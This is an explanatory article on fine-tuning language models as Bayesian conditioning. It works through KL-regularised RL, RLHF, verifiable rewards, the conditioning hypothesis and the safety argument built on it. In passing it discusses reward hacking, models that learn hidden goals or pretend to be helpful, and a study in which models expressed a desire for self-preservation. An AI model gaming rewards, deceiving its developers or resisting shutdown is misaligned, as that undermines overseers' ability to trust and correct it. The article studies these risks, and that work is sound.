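# If fine-tuning only sharpens a pretrained model, is it safe to treat it as Bayesian conditioning?

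## How fine-tuning changes a language model's probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it by adjusting its parameters until it predicts a vast body of human writing well. They then fine-tune it, training it further so that it answers questions, writes code or declines certain requests. Some researchers think fine-tuning mostly selects among behaviours the pretrained model already had, which some people find reassuring because those behaviours came from human text. Critics reply that strong enough selection can produce a model very different from the pretrained one. The disagreement is partly mathematical, but the mathematics requires only a few ideas from probability.

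### Language models as distributions

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

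$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each computed given the tokens before it, the whole reply has probability 0.36.

Most of the argument about fine-tuning can be made in terms of whole responses, without considering individual tokens. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats a model as one distribution over complete sequences. For a given prompt, this distribution assigns a probability to every possible response. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so it is usually more useful to look at the total for a class of responses, such as all those that solve the problem or all those that contain an insult. A behaviour with a total probability of 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand samples.

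Pretraining sets these probabilities by teaching the model to predict each token in the training text. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one given 0.01. Pretraining lowers the average loss, and the resulting model, before any fine-tuning, is called a base model.

A base model continues documents rather than answering questions. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models produced the fact but differed in the kind of text they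 put around it.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that the prediction objective favours imitating whatever the human-written training text contains, including threats, private details about living people and confident falsehoods. A base model therefore gives some probability to all of these.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities help to describe what fine-tuning does to a distribution. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

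$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a tuned model $P$ and a base model $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

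It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a base model has only four possible responses to some prompt, and consider three ways training might change it.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | KL from base (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Everything on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything on D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
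| Spread out, but differently | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.75 | 0.875 |

The last row has the same entropy as the base model even though its most likely response has changed, so entropy alone doesn't measure how far a model has moved. The two middle rows have the same entropy but different divergences, because D was less likely than A in the base model. Putting all the probability on a response that started at $p$ gives a divergence of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

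KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. If the base model produces two responses with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, and the tuned model produces each half the time, the tuned model's divergence from the base is about 4 bits. If the two models' probabilities are swapped, the divergence is about 1 bit. Fine-tuning usually uses the order shown in the formula, with the tuned model first. In that order, the divergence is large when training puts a lot of probability on something the base model rarely produced.

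### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers pair prompts with the responses they want, then continue training with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, counting only the response tokens. In Lambert's illustration, a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a model after supervised fine-tuning replies that the capital is Paris. Early recipes used around ten thousand examples, mostly written by people; Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by other models. This training raises the probability of text that resembles the examples. Because the examples come from outside the model, they can differ greatly from anything it would have written on its own.

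In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model trains on its own output. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that samples responses to a prompt, gives each a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The loop then repeats with the adjusted model, so the pool of responses changes during training.

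Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its rewards from a second model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which one a person will prefer. The standard version assigns each response a score $r$ and sets

$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the template, OpenAI trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

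A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and it makes mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for a restraint on training: a model that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the scorer's errors. That is one form of reward hacking, which means earning high reward by a route the designers did not intend. The usual remedy is KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which maximises

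$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point, and the first term is the average reward of the responses $\pi$ produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily $\pi$ is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

The four-response example shows how $\beta$ affects the objective. If D has a reward of 1 and the other responses have a reward of 0, the base model's average reward is 0.125. Moving all the probability onto D raises the average to 1, with a divergence of 3 bits, or 2.08 in the natural-logarithm units that training code normally uses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the objective is then 0.79, well above the 0.125 for the unchanged base model. With $\beta = 1$, it is −1.08, so the same move is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

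The frozen copy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which already differs somewhat from the base model. People often overlook this and describe the penalty as if it tied the final model directly to the pretrained one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. The check may compare the final answer with a known one. If the problem asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a response that ends in 77 earns 1 and any other earns 0. For code, the check can be a set of tests. In the simplest version, the reasoning before the answer isn't scored, and training may reuse the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. RLVR is now the usual way to produce models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*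 (2026) describes its extension to semi-verifiable tasks, where a grader scores responses against a written rubric.

Developers who train with verifiable rewards have also become less strict about keeping the model close to its starting point. Lambert reports that the developers of several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, removed the KL penalty altogether. Training runs had grown longer, automatic checks were harder to exploit than reward models, and they wanted the model to explore more widely. Any argument that relies on the penalty must account for these models.

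Most commercial models are trained with a mixture of these three methods, although separating them is useful for analysis. By 2026, developers commonly fine-tuned a general model on examples, trained several specialist copies of it with heavy reinforcement learning, and then trained a single final model to match the specialists. According to Lambert, DeepSeek V4 used more than ten specialists and Kimi K3 used nine.

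### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The reassuring view of fine-tuning borrows its language from Bayes' rule, which states how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. A prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the revised probability, and the rule makes it proportional to the product of the other two:

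$$P(H\mid E) = \frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose an anonymous user of a mathematics forum is either a specialist or an amateur. One user in five is a specialist, so the priors are 0.2 and 0.8. Specialists answer a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time and amateurs 30% of the time, so the likelihoods of a correct answer are 0.9 and 0.3. If the user answers correctly, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the specialist and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the amateur. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.42, gives posteriors of 0.43 and 0.57. The user is still more likely to be an amateur, but much less so than before.

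Each correct answer is three times as likely from a specialist, so each one triples the odds that the user is a specialist. If the answers are independent given the user's type, three correct answers raise the odds from 1 to 4 to 27 to 4, a posterior of 0.87. A prior of exactly zero would stay at zero, since zero times any likelihood is zero.

In the Bayesian account of fine-tuning, the hypotheses are the possible responses to a prompt. The base model's distribution over them is the prior, the reward takes the place of the likelihood, and the tuned model is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues proved that the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning has exactly this form. The comparison is appealing because a posterior only reweights its prior. Training that does the same, moving probability toward responses the base model could already produce without adding new ones, is called sharpening.

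A small experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how drastic reweighting can be. They rewarded open models for producing one particular film quotation, with no reward for a near miss, and measured how often it appeared in 10,000 samples before and after training. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9%, while the newer Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation before or after training. Training succeeded where the base model already produced the quotation sometimes, and it made that unusual response nearly the only one. The task is a toy, chosen so that the probabilities would be easy to measure, and producing a film quotation is very different from having a disposition to deceive or to help.

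Lambert uses the term "elicitation view" for the general idea that fine-tuning draws out what pretraining put in. He compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, which limits what a team can achieve in a season but leaves room for large gains. He expects the view to hold mainly for light fine-tuning. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. Lambert notes that developers have since dramatically increased the computation they use after pretraining.

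Both sides of the safety debate can cite the jump from 3.5% to 99.9%, one to argue that the behaviour was the base model's own, and the other to argue that the reward selected it from everything else the model might have written. They disagree about whether the pretrained distribution or the reward determines how the model behaves if training only reweights what was already there.

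## Fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning

Korbak and colleagues proved that the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning is a Bayesian posterior. People often cite this theorem for two further claims that do not follow from it. The first is that real training runs reach this posterior. The second, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) named the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, is roughly that the trained model behaves in general like the base model conditioned on something.

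### Deriving the optimum

Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to a response $x$, and $\pi(x)$ the probability after training. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Because $r(x)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, both sums fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

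The denominator is the starting distribution with each response scaled up or down according to its reward. The scaled values don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing by their total turns them into a distribution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Replacing the denominator in the previous line with $Z\pi^*(x)$ gives

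$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Training can't affect the first term, which depends only on the starting model, the reward and $\beta$. The divergence in the second term is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The proof requires $Z$ to be finite, which it is if the reward has an upper limit.

The last equation also shows that any distribution other than $\pi^*$ falls short of the best score by its divergence from $\pi^*$ times the penalty coefficient, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out.

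The formula predates its use with language models, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) credits it to a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine. Korbak and colleagues used it to argue that fine-tuning is better understood as inference than as reward maximisation. Their prior is a pretrained model, but when reinforcement learning starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, that model is the prior under the theorem.

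### Why the optimum is a posterior

With the possible responses as hypotheses and $\pi_0$ as the prior, Bayes' rule still needs some evidence. Korbak and colleagues supply it by introducing an event $O$, which one can picture as a judge approving the response. They stipulate that the probability of approval rises exponentially with the reward. Including $\beta$, it is $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, and Bayes' rule gives

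$$p(x \mid O) = \frac{p(O \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(O)} = \frac{e^{r(x)/\beta}\, \pi_0(x)}{Z}.$$

This is $\pi^*$ again. $Z$ is now the overall probability that the judge approves a response drawn from the starting model.

Since a probability can't exceed 1, this reading requires rewards of zero or less. This restriction is minor, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the posterior unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward functions have the same optimal model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone.

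Sometimes the event $O$ is concrete. If $r(x)$ is the log probability that $x$ is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, then $\pi^*$ is the starting model conditioned on its response being inoffensive. If $r(x)$ is an ordinary reward-model score, such as 2.7, the judge is only a way of interpreting the formula. Halving $\beta$ squares every approval probability, as if a second, independent judge had also approved.

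A formula for $\pi^*$ is not enough to sample from it. A language model writes one token at a time, and the correct probability for the first token depends on how well every possible continuation would score, which is too many to add up. Statisticians often handle such problems with variational inference, in which they choose a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and search it for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. In fine-tuning, the family is every distribution the network can produce under different settings of its parameters. Raising $J$ lowers the divergence from $\pi^*$, so KL-regularised reinforcement learning carries out this search.

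Dividing the same equation by $\beta$ shows that $J/\beta$ is at most $\log Z$, the log-probability of the evidence. This makes $J/\beta$ an evidence lower bound, in the terminology of variational inference. $J/\beta$ equals $\log Z$ only when the model matches the posterior.

*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a post based on the paper, notes that the posterior $\pi^*$ generally lies outside the family of distributions that a Transformer language model can represent. Under the Bayesian account, bad behaviour in a trained model may therefore come from either the wrong target or a poor approximation of the right one.

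### Hard and soft conditioning

Some criteria are all-or-nothing. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but is otherwise free to behave normally. The target is then

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, b(x)}{Z},$$

where $b(x)$ is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for an unacceptable one, and $Z$ is the total prior probability of the acceptable responses. This is hard conditioning, or conditioning in the ordinary sense of probability theory.

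Suppose a customer-service model has three possible replies to a complaint: a rude one with probability 0.6, a bland one with 0.3 and a helpful one with 0.1. Hard conditioning on "not rude" removes the rude reply and divides the other probabilities by 0.4, so the bland reply rises to 0.75 and the helpful one to 0.25. The bland reply is still three times as likely as the helpful one.

Rejection sampling can produce this distribution without training. Software generates a reply, discards it if it is rude, and tries again. Here it would need 2.5 attempts on average for each reply it kept.

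Soft reweighting uses a graded reward. In this example, the rude reply gets 0, the bland one gets 1 and the helpful one gets 2, with $\beta = 1$.

| Reply | Prior | After hard conditioning | Reward | Prior × $e^{r}$ | After soft reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Bland | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Helpful | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The rude reply is still possible but less likely. The odds between the two polite replies have also changed, from 3:1 to about 1.1:1, because their rewards differ. A smaller $\beta$ would shift those odds further toward the helpful reply.

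These numbers also satisfy the equation for $J$. The soft posterior has an average reward of 1.06 and a divergence of 0.30 from the prior, so it scores 0.77. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.50. A model that always gave the helpful reply would get the maximum reward of 2, minus a penalty of 2.30, for a score of −0.30. In both cases, the score falls short of 0.77 by the model's divergence from the soft posterior.

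Soft reweighting is also equivalent to hard conditioning, if the condition is approval by a judge whose verdict on the same reply can vary at random. Subtracting 2 from every reward and exponentiating gives approval probabilities of 0.14 for rude replies, 0.37 for bland ones and 1 for helpful ones. If a judge approved replies at those rates, the approved replies would have the mixture in the last column.

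Verifiable rewards, which are usually 0 or 1, fall in between. If both polite replies earn 1 and the rude one earns 0, the odds of polite against rude grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, while the odds between the polite replies stay at 3 to 1. The rude reply still has a probability of 0.36 when $\beta = 1$, but less than one in ten thousand when $\beta = 0.1$, which is close enough to hard conditioning for most purposes.

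The KL penalty preserves the prior's relative odds among equally rewarded outputs. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe a reward of 1 if a camera frame contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and treat maximising it as equivalent to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. But every distribution made up entirely of cat pictures earns the maximum reward, including one that repeats a single picture. Adding even a very small KL penalty favours keeping the cat pictures in the same proportions as in the prior.

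Graded rewards are often harder to interpret this way. Hubinger and colleagues consider rewarding a model for images that people find beautiful. High reward might correspond to a more beautiful world, to one rater's tastes, or to an author trying to please that rater. They recommend asking people for the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property and using its logarithm as the reward, so that the evidence has a definite meaning. If that isn't possible, they suggest a bounded reward, which limits the update. If rewards span a range of 2 and $\beta$ is 1, training to the optimum can't change the odds between any two responses by a factor of more than $e^2$, or about 7.4.

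### Why any reweighting counts as a posterior

The theorem starts from a reward and finds the optimal model. It is just as easy to start from a model and find a reward that makes it optimal. Take any tuned distribution $\pi$ and set

$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

If the reward is defined as $r(x) = \beta \log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$, then $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ equals $\pi(x)$, and $Z$ is 1. Every tuned model is therefore the exact posterior for the reward defined this way. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) states this explicitly and applies it to any fine-tuned model, whatever method produced it.

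Suppose someone fine-tunes the customer-service model until it gives the rude reply 98% of the time and each of the other two 1%. With $\beta = 1$, this model is the exact posterior for rewards of 0.49, −3.40 and −2.30. A model fine-tuned to be kind would also be an exact posterior, with different rewards.

The only restriction is that the tuned model must stay inside the prior's exact support, since no finite reward can raise a probability of zero. A standard language model gives every token some positive probability, so this rules out almost nothing. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), for example, picks a target distribution in advance and builds the reward from the log-ratio between the target and the reference, which makes that target the exact optimum of KL-regularised training.

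Calling a tuned model a posterior becomes informative once someone has fixed the reward independently of the result. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula as

$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

When the reward is known, we can test this by plotting the log of the ratio between each response's tuned and starting probabilities against its reward. The responses to any one prompt should fall on a straight line with slope $1/\beta$. If they don't, the model is not the posterior for the reward its developers used, though it is still the posterior for some other reward.

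Mitchell and colleagues applied the log-ratio to a different prior. They took the difference in log-probabilities between a fine-tuned and a base model with 7 billion parameters and added it, token by token, to the log-probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter base model. In their example, the small tuned model correctly treated a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as asking for his place of birth but couldn't supply the city, which the large base model could. Across three model families and two sets of prompts, such combinations achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from fine-tuning the large model itself, as judged by GPT-4. This suggests that the effects of fine-tuning are partly separable from those of pretraining. It doesn't show that either model had reached the optimum for a reward chosen in advance.

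The algebra needs more care when a model interacts with something outside itself, such as a search engine. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that if the environment responds at random, the original reward cannot be recovered exactly from the two models' probabilities, because terms for the expected value of the next situation fail to cancel. Conditioning a whole transcript on success would also make both good queries and lucky search results more likely, whereas training can change only the queries. A commenter on the Korbak post raised the interactive case, and the reply was to treat the model as a collection of distributions, one for each situation. The formula then holds for each step, but each step needs its own estimate of how well things will go afterwards.

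### Whether training reaches the posterior

Checking whether a real model has reached $\pi^*$ means measuring its divergence from $\pi^*$, which is $\log Z - J/\beta$ by the equation for $J$. Researchers can estimate $J$ by sampling from the trained model and scoring the results. $Z$ is much harder to estimate because it is the average of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ over the starting model's responses, and a few rare responses may account for nearly all of it. If one response in a million has $r/\beta = 20$ and the others have 0, $Z$ is about 486. A thousand samples would almost certainly miss the rare response and give an estimate of 1.

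Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* with a sampler that extends many partial responses in parallel. A learned function predicts how well each will eventually score, and the sampler copies the promising ones and drops the rest. This gives a lower bound on $\log Z$ and, when an exact sample from the posterior is available, an upper bound. Researchers can then estimate the divergence between a trained model and its target in both directions. Both directions matter because training minimises only one. If the posterior is split evenly between two responses and the model always gives the first, the divergence that training minimises is 0.69, while the reverse divergence is infinite. Supporting the claim requires measurements like these on models trained in the ordinary way.

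There are reasons to expect a fine-tuned model to differ from the Bayesian posterior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much of classical RLHF, as one approximate optimiser of the objective, with several parts that each have to work. In RLHF experiments, the average reward also rises roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from the starting model, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues mention but their account doesn't explain.

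The penalty in the training code may also differ from the one in the theorem. Code typically estimates the divergence from a batch of sampled responses, then differentiates that estimate with respect to the model's parameters. This accounts for how the parameters affect the probability of each response in the batch, but not for how they affect which responses the model would produce. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that the resulting gradient is generally incorrect, and warns that the mistake might affect popular open-source projects. With the simplest estimate, the log-ratio, the gradient averages to zero on the model's own samples, so the penalty doesn't systematically push the parameters in any direction.

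*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several ways of including the penalty and finds that the gradient is unbiased only when the plain log-ratio is added to the reward. A common alternative, popularised by the reasoning-model algorithm GRPO, gives a biased gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that GRPO also samples from a slightly older copy of the model without correcting the penalty for the difference. These errors can be fixed with careful programming, but until they are, the $\beta$ in a run's settings is an unreliable guide to the posterior that the run approaches.

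Many developers don't use an explicit penalty. Some train on reward alone and stop when the divergence reaches a threshold. Others rely on PPO, which limits how far the model moves at each step. Hubinger and colleagues call both of these implicit KL regularisation. They don't believe the formal result covers either, but they suspect the difference may not matter much in practice. Their evidence is an experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which an explicit penalty increased the learned scorer's reward at a given divergence but not the true reward.

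That evidence is indirect, because many distributions lie at the same distance from the prior, and two training methods can match in score without arriving at the same one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the higher scores from the learned reward model imply a different policy. For runs with no penalty and no early stopping, the theorem doesn't identify a unique posterior when several responses tie for the highest reward, so the outcome depends on the algorithm and how long it runs.

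### The conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues define the RLHF conditioning hypothesis as the claim that RLHF is well modelled as producing a predictive model that implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, for example, an agent. A predictive model, in their sense, works out what the world behind a text is probably like and predicts what would come next. A prompt gives the model evidence about that world, and on this hypothesis fine-tuning gives it more evidence of the same kind without changing how it predicts. They judged the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". The broader conditioning hypothesis makes the same claim about fine-tuning in general.

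Korbak distinguishes this hypothesis from his own result, which concerns only the distribution that maximises the objective. The difference appears on prompts outside training. Suppose a base model imitates the users of the mathematics forum in the earlier example, a mix of specialists and amateurs that answers correctly 42% of the time. Developers then reward correct answers to one question. If fine-tuning conditioned the model on this as evidence about the author, the probability of a specialist would rise from 0.2 to 0.43, as before, and the model would answer a second, unrewarded question correctly 56% of the time.

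The formula for $\pi^*$ does not imply that learning carries over from one prompt to another. It is derived separately for each prompt, and a prompt that never appears in training contributes nothing to the objective. A network that learned to answer a training prompt well but got worse on an unseen one could score just as well as a network that did well on both. Any carryover comes from the network and the way training changes it.

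Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. A model that predicts people must contain machinery for representing how they pursue goals, and training might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs directly. Alternatively, the condition developers want might be complicated to encode, and training might then favour a simpler agent that has its own goal, works out what the reward requires and does it. Either model could match $\pi^*$ on every training prompt.

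Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine what the model is conditioned on. Training for helpfulness could make the model predict the behaviour of a very helpful AI, or of an AI that is pretending to be helpful. Both predictions fit the rewards equally well, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the rewards stop.

Evidence about the hypothesis therefore has to come from outside the rewarded tasks. Researchers can prompt the base model with an explicit condition, record how it behaves on a range of unrelated tasks, and check whether the tuned model changes in the same way. They can also examine the network's internal computations for signs that a goal has replaced prediction. Results that merely fit the hypothesis don't help much. Hubinger and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models began with a higher true reward but otherwise responded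 to training similarly. A better prior would explain this, but Hubinger and colleagues concede that rival accounts might well have predicted it too.

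## The safety argument built on conditioning

If a fine-tuned model behaves like its base model conditioned on something, anyone who understands the base model already knows a good deal about the tuned one. Several researchers draw some comfort from this. Their reasoning, in its simplest form, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The pretrained distribution consists mostly of familiar, human-like behaviour.
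2. Fine-tuning only reweights that distribution.
3. Reweighting preserves the distribution's character.
4. Therefore, the tuned model will be understandable and is unlikely to have alien goals.

An alien goal here means one that no person would have and that people wouldn't normally give to a character they invent. The conclusion still leaves room for plenty of danger, since greed and resentment aren't alien in this sense.

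### How firmly people hold the premises

Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, makes a strong case that pretraining produces human-like behaviour, because the model gets its abilities by imitating people. He argues that building abilities through reinforcement learning instead tends to create a model that ruthlessly pursues high scores. His example is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he believes had no reinforcement learning. It was badly misaligned, but it was crazy in a human-like way. A commenter found this less comforting, because human writing also includes the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens. Training that mixes and exaggerates such material in pursuit of reward could produce almost any behaviour.

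People are less confident that fine-tuning only reweights. Korbak and colleagues proved this for the optimum of one training objective, and Hubinger and colleagues thought the wider hypothesis was plausible but uncertain. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) think that treating fine-tuning strictly as conditioning is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning led to correct moves on hard chess puzzles that had been nearly absent beforehand.

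The claim that reweighting preserves a model's character has the least support. If a librarian discards every book except those about poisons, every remaining book came from the original library, but the collection has a very different character. How much a model's character changes depends on the condition and how strongly training applies it. A reader of Hubinger and colleagues asked whether the KL penalties used in practice are so weak that training resembles a Bayesian update on 50 copies of each example. If one copy raised the odds of a response by 10%, 50 copies would multiply them by about 117.

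### Conditioning as the safest known route

Hubinger and colleagues concluded in 2023 that conditioning a predictive model was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of a language model. They also warned that the approach had potentially fatal problems.

They are optimistic because prediction is a simple training objective. A network could learn a hidden goal of its own during training, and they think developers have a better chance of avoiding this when the objective is only to predict data. They also hope for a predictor that makes the best prediction it can at each moment, without steering the text or the world toward something easier to predict.

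Developers would still have to make such a model predict the right thing. Hubinger and colleagues compare the pretraining data to footage from a camera pointed at the world. A developer can condition the model on what the camera shows but not on the facts behind it. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the best solution the model could produce.

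Demanding conditions carry a further risk. A real solution is very unlikely to appear today, so a capable predictor given one might infer that it came from a strange source, such as a malign superintelligence that had tricked everyone. The predictor would then write what that superintelligence would write. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend predicting humans who do complex tasks in a world without AIs. They consider it highly unsafe to ask a model to predict itself or another AI.

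Commercial fine-tuning does almost the opposite by training the model to speak as an AI assistant. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own output, which Hubinger and colleagues think raises the risk that it will imitate AIs. Their endorsement of careful conditioning is therefore little evidence that ordinary chatbots are safe.

Critics in online discussions doubted that the proposal could compete with other methods. Its main advantage is that developers know what they have conditioned on. If they try prompts until the results look better, they lose that advantage and are doing something close to reinforcement learning by hand. If conditioning also draws out less of a model's ability, they would need a larger and more dangerous model to do the same work. A supporter replied that larger models were coming anyway, so it was worth learning how to avoid the dangers of powerful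 predictors.

### Whether conditioning is safer than reinforcement learning

In a related debate under the forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter argued that a conditioned base model is relatively safe because its outputs are weighted by a good approximation of how the real world works, and that RLHF changes this approximation. If developers use RLHF to make rude conversations less likely, for example, the model has to represent a world in which people are politer than they really are, which could alter its other predictions in unintended ways.

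A defender of RLHF replied that supervised fine-tuning causes almost all of these changes, and did not see what safety property a model loses by predicting human demonstrators instead of internet text. The defender asked for a detailed argument, or more direct evidence, that these side effects could be catastrophic. The original commenter agreed that the concern also applied to supervised fine-tuning, but worried more about RLHF because developers were likely to scale it up.

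Another participant distinguished between two models that produce identical deceptive text, one that learned to deceive through fine-tuning and one that accurately predicts what a deceptive person would write. The participant argued that the predictor should be easier to study, because its training penalises any distortion of its probabilities and does not reward it for hiding how it works. A sceptic answered that both models choose outputs with the same expected effects, and that describing only one of them as fighting its developers sounded like anthropomorphism. The distinction could matter to a researcher who examines the network's internals, but it offers little protection to someone who acts on the text.

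The two sides came closest to agreeing that a model that imitates people won't deliberately do things its demonstrators wouldn't, while a model trained for reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. But this favours imitating well-chosen people, which is only one kind of conditioning. The defender thought conditioning a model on an action leading to some desired consequence would be radically less safe than having it predict demonstrations made in a laboratory.

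Even the starting distribution may contain worrying behaviour. Some participants cited an Anthropic study in which RLHF models expressed a desire for self-preservation. Another pointed out that the study found much the same behaviour in sufficiently large pretrained models without RLHF.

Developers can condition on reward without reinforcement learning by training a decision transformer, a model that predicts a score before producing the text that receives it. They can then request a score that is good but not extreme, which makes the model less likely to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues like this control but warn that a careless user could request a score far above any in the training data, and so demand much more capability than intended.

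### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog in February 2026, proposed a version of the safety argument that fits commercial assistants better. They separate the network from the Assistant, the character whose side of the conversation the network writes. During pretraining, the network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Fine-tuning then refines the network's representation of the Assistant. The response in each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

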